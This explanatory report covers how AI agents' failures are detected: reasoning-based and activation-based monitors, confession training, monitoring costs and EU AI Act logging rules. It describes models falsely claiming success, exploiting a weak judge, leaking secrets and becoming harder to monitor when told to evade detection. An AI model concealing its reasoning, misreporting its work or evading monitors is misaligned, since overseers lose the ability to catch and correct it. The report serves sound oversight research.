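*Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025 by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how much an agent's reasoning text helps a monitor detect things like cheating on a coding task, sabotage, or the influence of a hint. It compared monitors that received only the agent's reasoning, only its actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything.

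The researchers scored a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases it cleared. The earlier refund detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and random guessing would score 0.25. Unlike precision, this score doesn't fall when failures become rarer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises tests of monitors that saw an agent's actions, its reasoning, or everything. Monitors with only the actions got middling scores. Those with only the reasoning did significantly better, and those with everything generally did best. The summary describes reasoning as substantially more useful than actions alone in almost every setting. Longer reasoning also tended to be more informative. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have had an advantage in reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

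An important exception for detecting silent failures is a group of tests called Flaky-tools, in which the agent couldn't succeed because something essential was missing. For example, a question about a chart came without the chart, or every tool call failed. The monitor had to catch agents that claimed success anyway or hid that they couldn't do the task. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the only misses the researchers found seemed to come from wrong labels, but in Flaky-tools they found real cases that weren't evident from the reasoning. Their explanation is that a model can claim to have finished a task without planning the claim in writing. Reasoning text may therefore be poor evidence of false success, and checking the final state works better.

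*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when given only actions. It studied models that run their internal layers repeatedly before producing each word. With more repetitions, one model's final answers often became shorter and left out explanations that its reasoning still contained.

Reasoning text has become less informative in some newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline also affects monitors with full context.

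Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, so the decline may be smaller in ordinary use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra behaved better or because its misbehaviour was harder for the monitor to notice.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

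A model's reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it leaves out some of the model's computation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that works through a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work.

This is a good argument for using reasoning to detect failures. Diagnosis demands more, because a developer who repairs the stated cause wastes the effort if the real cause was something else. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways the two can differ:

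- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification for it.
- The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation.
- The wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. OpenAI found no evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose the refund agent picked order 4471 because it was first in the list, but gave as its reason that the customer's item was on that order. A developer who believed this explanation would look for the fault in the lookup service, which was working correctly.

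Researchers can test for such justifications by adding a cue to the prompt. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four possible answers and a note saying that a Stanford professor favours one of them. Suppose a model picks that answer 25% of the time without the note and 85% of the time with it. The note must account for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the cases in which the model sees the note and picks the professor's answer. A monitor should find signs of the note's influence in at least that share of those cases. If it doesn't, either the reasoning leaves out the influence or the monitor has missed it.

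Monitors did very badly on one test of this kind, in which a model judged whether the author of a real-life anecdote was in the wrong. The researchers looked for verdicts that changed because the model believed the user was the author or because the user had given an opinion. The model's reasoning did not reliably show whether it was trying to please the user.

Chance can also make a cue seem influential when it isn't, and a monitor can't detect an influence that isn't there. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues began using some runs to select cases and the rest to score them. They found that an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training was due to this noise.

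A developer can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts it cites and rerunning the decision. If the agent wrote that it chose order 4471 because it was the latest, she can edit the dates in a test copy of the database so that a different order is the latest, then have the agent decide again several times. If it still picks 4471 just as often, the date probably wasn't the reason.

Davies and Bearman say reasoning is worth monitoring only if the model needs to write it out to do complex tasks, the text is readable and reflects the real computation, and a monitor catches more harm with it than from actions alone. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of the measurements Davies and Bearman recommend, but none publishes the full set. A company that uses another developer's model may not receive the reasoning at all. Guan and colleagues had to exclude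 several Gemini and Claude models because outside users could get only summaries. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning text.

### Asking the agent to confess

A developer can also ask the agent what it did. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The questions helped monitors, mostly through the reasoning the model wrote before answering and less through the answers themselves.

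OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to give more honest answers. A confession is a second output the model writes on request after its main answer. It lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for reporting that it broke a rule.

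OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of violations it left unconfessed would be 8.8% if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI suggests that a truthful account is easier to produce than a consistent false one.

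Almost all the missed violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, which seriously limits the use of self-reports for detecting silent failures. An agent that knowingly skipped an identity check might report it, but one that misread 4417 as 4471 could sincerely report that it had followed every instruction.

The confession might still catch the error if it makes the model compare its work with the request again. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it labelled each one with the required number. When it wrote the confession, it checked the first sentence and admitted that the count appeared to be wrong.

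On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a related method called self-incrimination, which trains a model to make its own misbehaviour visible without trying to change what it does. It reduced undetected successful attacks at least as well as the alternatives did. One alternative trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, but this also reduced its compliance with legitimate ones from 97% to 4%.

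### Admissions that vary with training

Without training aimed at honesty, how often a model admits failure can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model had already learned to report failures, but this further training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, yet the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

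The researchers then kept the random seed and data fixed, changing only how the computer divided up the calculations, which altered tiny rounding errors. The admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. As a comparison, they trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" when the prompt ended with one marker but not when it ended with another. After training, 19 of 20 versions followed this rule perfectly. When no rule governed the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. This suggests admissions would be more consistent if training specified when the model should make them.

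Larger models also varied in how often they admitted failure, although their success rates varied more too. A shop that sends admitted failures to a human should therefore measure the admission rate again whenever its supplier updates the model, since the agent could admit fewer of its failures even if its success rate stays the same.

### Admitting a failure and explaining it

An agent that says "I refunded the wrong order" helps someone detect the failure. If it adds "I confused two similar numbers," it also offers a diagnosis, which may be wrong even when the admission is right. OpenAI notes that confessions focus on whether the model violated instructions, while reasoning text can show how it arrived at its answer.

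*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared how well six leading models judged an author's age with how they explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. But in separate sessions, it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. Stereotypes may well have misled it, so its explanations may have been correct, but its ability to explain mistakes fluently did not mean that it judged age well.

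Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations, asked what they would do, and compared the answers with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the models understated how often they would behave harmfully. Asking what AI assistants in general would do gave slightly better predictions (0.16), so what little the models got right may reflect general knowledge of AI systems. A developer who wants to know how often an agent confuses order numbers should test it on more orders instead of asking it.

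### Measuring distance from a normal run

Activations can contain signs of trouble that the agent never puts into words. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares an agent's activations with those from successful runs:

1. Collect trusted runs, meaning runs known to have succeeded, and record the activations just before the model acts at each step.
2. Calculate the average and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of each internal value across those runs.
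3. For each step of a new run, measure how many standard deviations each value is from its average, and combine these into one distance.
4. Score the run by its largest distance.
5. Flag the run if its score is higher than about 90% of the trusted runs' scores.

If *h*ₜ,ᵢ is internal value *i* at step *t*, *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its average and standard deviation in the trusted runs, and *d* is the number of values, the distance is:

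*z*ₜ = √[(1/*d*) × Σᵢ ((*h*ₜ,ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ)²]

The model in the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 such values. Suppose it had only two, with averages of 5 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. A step with values of 6 and 14 would be one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so its distance would be √((1² + 2²)/2), or about 1.58. If no other step were further away, the whole run would score 1.58.

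The main test used 660 τ-bench runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| What the method uses | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Similarity of the text to trusted runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A judge's estimate (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

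The activations clearly beat transcript length and text similarity. Their advantage over counting steps is less certain, because the margins of error overlap and the two methods were almost equal on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where failed runs were not noticeably longer, activations were much more useful than step counts. The judge's low score is weak evidence against judges in general, since newer models have done far better on other tasks.

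Many of the failed runs had a visible sign of trouble, such as an error message from a tool. When Naagarajan and Streif compared only runs without tool errors (73 failures and 62 successes), the AUROC fell to 0.624. This figure is more relevant to the refund run, in which every tool reported success.

Even that figure may be too optimistic for the refund run, because the agent gave up in most of the failures studied. The researchers warn that detecting subtle harmful actions may require other signals. On mathematical and financial questions, where the failure was a confident wrong answer, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 depending on the model and task.

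### Why a high distance does not name a cause

A high distance shows only that the model's internal state was unusual compared with the trusted runs. In the example with two values, a step with values of 4 and 6 would also have a distance of 1.58, although both values differ from the average in the opposite direction. Because the score combines thousands of differences, it doesn't show which values changed or how.

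In one retail run, the agent requested an exchange using a made-up order number, W0000000. The text looked like a normal request, but the activations were far from those of the trusted runs. An unusual but legitimate customer request might also produce activations far from the trusted runs, so the developer would have to read the trace to tell the two apart.

Naagarajan and Streif also looked for individual features inside the model that were active in failed runs but inactive in trusted ones. They found almost none, so the signal seems to be spread across the model, and a developer can't just look up which feature caused the alarm.

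The distance is also a poor guide to where a failure began. On the three sets of failures where the last-step rule did best, the most abnormal step matched the labeled step only 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. This is partly because the labels usually mark where the agent gave up. The most abnormal step may also be a consequence of an earlier mistake, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found in their work on locating failures.

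A probe trained to recognise one kind of behaviour can be more specific. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested methods for detecting when gpt-oss-20b was about to leak a secret. Across 1,995 calls to the model, a probe on the model's activations during reasoning had an AUROC of 0.93. Two language models that read the same reasoning, with the secret hidden, scored 0.60 and 0.36.

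Unlike the two monitors, the probe had learned from labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are always better than text. An alarm from this probe would alert a developer to a likely leak, which is more helpful than a general sign of abnormality. The developer still wouldn't know whether a badly written instruction or another agent's persuasion had caused it.

Activation monitoring also requires access that many users don't have. A shop that rents a model over the internet normally can't record the model's activations. It could run the trace through a separate open model and analyse that model's activations, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues do for agents whose internal states are inaccessible. Those activations show how the second model processed the trace, so they can't reveal anything about the agent's computation that isn't in the trace.

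The detector also needs trusted runs from the same agent doing the same kind of work. Naagarajan and Streif tested it on τ-bench mainly with Llama 3.1, because the other models they tried rarely produced enough successful runs to show what a normal run looked like.

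## What built-in monitoring costs and where it is worth having

A shop that monitors its refund agent has to store traces, run checks and pay people to look into the alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the agent does. A wrong refund can lose the shop money, while a clumsy meeting summary may waste only a few minutes of somebody's time.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

In its September 2025 report, Partnership on AI argued that an agent's real-time actions directly cause incidents, so companies should monitor those actions and be ready to intervene while the agent is working. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three factors:

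- Stakes: how serious the consequences of a failure could be.
- Reversibility: how easily someone can correct or undo what the agent did.
- Affordances: what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

The table applies them to the refund agent and to an agent that writes up meetings.

| Factor | Refund agent | Meeting summarizer |
|---|---|---|
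| Stakes | High, because it can reach customers' personal and financial data | Low, unless the meeting concerns something like a patient's treatment |
| Reversibility | Low, because it moves money and sends messages | High, as long as it only saves a draft |
| Affordances | Few: two fixed tools | Few: one fixed task and no memory of earlier meetings |

The refund agent has few affordances, but one of its two tools can do lasting damage. Partnership on AI gives examples for each factor but no formula for combining them. A small change can also move an agent into another category. If the summarizer could email its notes to everyone invited, including a client, its mistakes would be much harder to undo. It therefore makes more sense to decide on monitoring for each action than for the whole agent. The shop might check every refund request but not order lookups.

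Partnership on AI's evidence that detection reduces harm comes from safety-critical industries. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiment, detecting faults during the run let many more runs pass, though they had planted the faults themselves.

### What the money and time go on

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe the costs for a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical.

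They give no figure for storage, but the volume looks manageable if only text is kept. The benchmark runs that Kapoor and colleagues collected averaged 115,000 tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 such runs a day would fill about 4.6 gigabytes, or 840 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary disk. Screenshots and database copies would need far more space. Computing is likely to be the larger expense, because a judge that read all this text would process more than a billion tokens a day.

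Srikumar and Nguyen suggest sampling, as in network security, where companies may log only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling this sparsely is a poor way to find silent failures. If 2% of 10,000 refunds fail, a one-in-1,000 sample has ten refunds and an 82% chance of containing no failures. The shop could instead keep every trace until its nightly comparison of refunds with requests, then delete most traces of refunds that match.

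A check before an action delays that action, unlike a check after the run. The delay is almost zero when a program compares two order numbers, but it may be hours when a supervisor does the check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wait for text by checking it in batches as the model writes. A refund can't be sent in batches, so the scaffold has to hold the whole request.

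Traces also create privacy risks. To diagnose a bad meeting summary, a developer may need the full transcript, which can be far more sensitive than the summary. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format for traces to include rules on what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it.

Often no single company has the whole record. The shop may have the payment database, while its supplier has the prompts and tool calls and the model's developer has the full reasoning. The shop could then detect the wrong refund by itself but would need the others' help to diagnose it. Some records may never have been created. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI finds that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

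Staff time may be the hardest cost to reduce. If 2% of 10,000 daily refunds fail, the detector from the earlier example raises 1,140 alarms, of which 160 are correct. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, that is 95 hours of work a day, or about 12 full-time staff. Experts needed 27 minutes per failure for Who&When, and at that rate diagnosing the 160 real failures would take another 72 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout.

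Companies seem to be relying less on automated checks alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. The surveys were only a month apart, so some of the drop may come from differences in who answered.

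According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, but 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output. A survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Cisco, which sells monitoring software, found that companies are deploying agents faster than they can monitor them (Gibson, 2026, *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*).

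### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few

Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers as proof that monitoring can come to require much less computation, since the classifiers' computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1%. These classifiers stop people from extracting harmful information from Claude, such as help with chemical weapons, but do not look for failed tasks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) called the first version's extra computing cost "moderate". Anthropic later reported it as 23.7% and described a new version that adds roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues explain the steps in between, and the two middle overheads in the table are estimates based on the cost ratios they give.

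| Design | Relative cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | Starting point | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 50% more than the first design | About 36% |
| A small classifier on everything and a larger one on flagged cases | 5.4 times cheaper than the second design | About 7% |
| A probe on everything and larger checks on flagged cases | 40 times cheaper than the second design | About 1% |

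The second design cost more but more than halved the rate of successful attacks. The third kept that protection and saved money by sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂ and a share *q* of cases goes on to the second, then:

average cost = *c*₁ + *qc*₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one. With *c*₂ set to 1, average compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to save. The final design replaced this first check with a probe that reads activations Claude has already computed, which adds very little compute. An earlier Anthropic experiment had found that reusing the model's own computation could match a separate classifier with about 25% overhead.

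Some of the savings came from updating the larger classifier rather than from two-stage checking. The update alone made that classifier three times cheaper, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the rest of the third design. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, and the same checks could add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

The two-stage design also reduces false alarms. A flag from the first check triggers a second check instead of a refusal, so the first check can be oversensitive. In a month of use, the final system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

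A shop could similarly have a judge reread the 1,140 flagged refunds. If the judge catches 90% of the real failures among them and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs, it produces 144 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Precision rises from 14% to 75%, and people review 193 cases instead of 1,140. But the judge drops 16 failures that the first check caught, and it can't recover the 40 that the first check missed because it only rereads flagged runs. The gain would be smaller if both checks tend to make mistakes on the same runs.

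However, the shop should not expect Anthropic's 1%. It probably can't read the model's activations, and detecting a wrong order number is a different task from detecting harmful requests. Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector for failed tasks also did much worse on runs without tool errors, and the wrong refund produces no tool error. The shop's best first check is probably a program that compares order numbers.

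### Sorting alarms before people read them

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to decide which alarms a person should read. In 220 runs, an agent system checked made-up financial documents for an audit. Of the 120 sets of documents, 100 contained one planted error, such as a total that did not match.

The system also had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Monitors with different scopes picked up different problems:

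| Scope | Findings | What the monitors picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Within one run | 10,136 | Mainly fields that did not fit because the system treated every document as an invoice |
| Across runs | 97 | Runs with unusually incomplete data or unusual timing |
| Structure of the system | 220 | A gap between the number of documents listed and the number processed |

The researchers sent 243 of the 10,453 findings to people and left the rest to automated tracking, a 43-fold reduction in the number people had to review. But 220 of the 243 arose because the simulator counted hidden Mac files as documents, so only 23 had other causes.

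The reduction also doesn't show that people received the right findings. The researchers assigned a severity to each monitor in advance, so the split mostly reflects how often each monitor raised an alarm. A simpler reduction was also available, because one monitor produced 10,057 findings about the same invoice defect and a developer needs to read only one of them.

None of the monitors could distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that a defect affecting every document can hide smaller mistakes, and they recommend monitoring early so that developers can fix such defects first. Their results are not evidence that these monitors would catch a single wrong refund.

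Comparing runs could still help diagnose the failure. If every refund for one product goes to the wrong order, the shop should check the lookup service first. Mismatches scattered across products would make it more likely that the model is mixing up orders, though neither pattern is proof.

### When to stop a flagged run

At 14% precision, about six of every seven alarms are false. Stopping every flagged run can still pay if a failure costs much more than an unnecessary stop. Let *H* be the harm that stopping a failing run averts, and *C* the cost of stopping a good one. Stopping pays if:

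precision × *H* > (1 − precision) × *C*

With a precision of 0.14, *H* must be more than 0.86/0.14, or about six times *C*. This assumes that:

- the alarm comes before the payment, so stopping averts the full harm;
- every flagged run is equally likely to be a failure;
- every wrongful stop costs the same;
- the only choices are to stop the run or let it continue.

Suppose a wrongful stop costs the shop $5 in staff time and annoyance. Stopping flagged runs saves money if a wrong refund costs more than about $31. If a wrong refund costs $100, stopping all 1,140 flagged runs prevents $16,000 of harm and costs $4,900. If a wrong refund costs $20, stopping them prevents $3,200 of harm and still costs $4,900.

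The required ratio depends heavily on precision. The first four rows use the same detector at different failure rates, and the last uses the program from the earlier example that compares order numbers.

| Check | Share of runs that fail | Precision | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.5% | 4% | 25 × *C* |
| Detector | 2% | 14% | 6 × *C* |
| Detector | 5% | 30% | 2.4 × *C* |
| Detector | 20% | 67% | 0.5 × *C* |
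| Order-number comparison | 2% | 94% | 0.06 × *C* |

If stopping the agent prevents only half the harm, the ratios double. Stopping may prevent nothing if the agent has already taken an irreversible action, as happened between checks in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The harm also varies from one refund to the next, so the shop could stop only flagged refunds above about $30. It could also hold each flagged refund for a quick review. At $2 per review, checking all 1,140 flagged refunds costs $2,280, or about $14 for each failure caught. Review would then be worthwhile at a lower level of harm than stopping the refunds, provided the reviewers decide correctly and the short delay does no damage.

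For the meeting summarizer, a bad summary and a missing one may be about equally annoying. Stopping a bad summary would then prevent far less than six times the harm caused by wrongly stopping a good one, so the scaffold should deliver the summary with a note that it may contain mistakes.

### Constraining the agent instead

Some people object that developers should limit what an agent can do instead of monitoring it, for example by running it in a sandbox (a closed environment where its actions can't affect anything outside) or taking away its riskier tools. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that these constraints matter but work only for failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring is needed for the rest.

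The objection is strong when the failure is as easy to foresee as a wrong order number. The shop could have the customer select her order from a list and make the refund tool accept only that order. The agent then couldn't enter the wrong number, and nobody would have to review an alarm. A cap on refunds would limit the damage from other mistakes.

But if the list shows her item under the wrong order, the constraint locks in the mistake. Constraints also make agents less useful, and developers have been giving agents more freedom. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

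But their reply overstates what monitoring can do. Many monitors are designed to detect only failures that somebody has foreseen. The checks in Wu's personal assistant, for example, missed failures that nobody had anticipated. Catching those takes a detailed record and a person who notices that something is wrong. Constraints can make that person's job easier, because an agent with fewer tools has fewer ways to fail.

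### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

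*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, also requires the company that uses the system to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs under the company's control for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template, according to the law firm Steptoe.

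As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

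An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the sensitive areas in *High-risk AI systems*, and they include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A meeting summarizer would normally fall outside these areas too, but it could come under the high-risk rules if an employer used its notes to evaluate staff. Some duties already apply outside the high-risk category. The law firm Cooley says that companies launching chatbots since 2 August 2026 must tell users they are dealing with AI.

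Even where the logging rules apply, they may not guarantee the evidence needed for a diagnosis. Article 12 sets out what logs are for, but it specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A log could therefore leave out the list of orders the agent received. Companies must keep only the logs they control, so a business that rents its agent may depend on its supplier for the rest.
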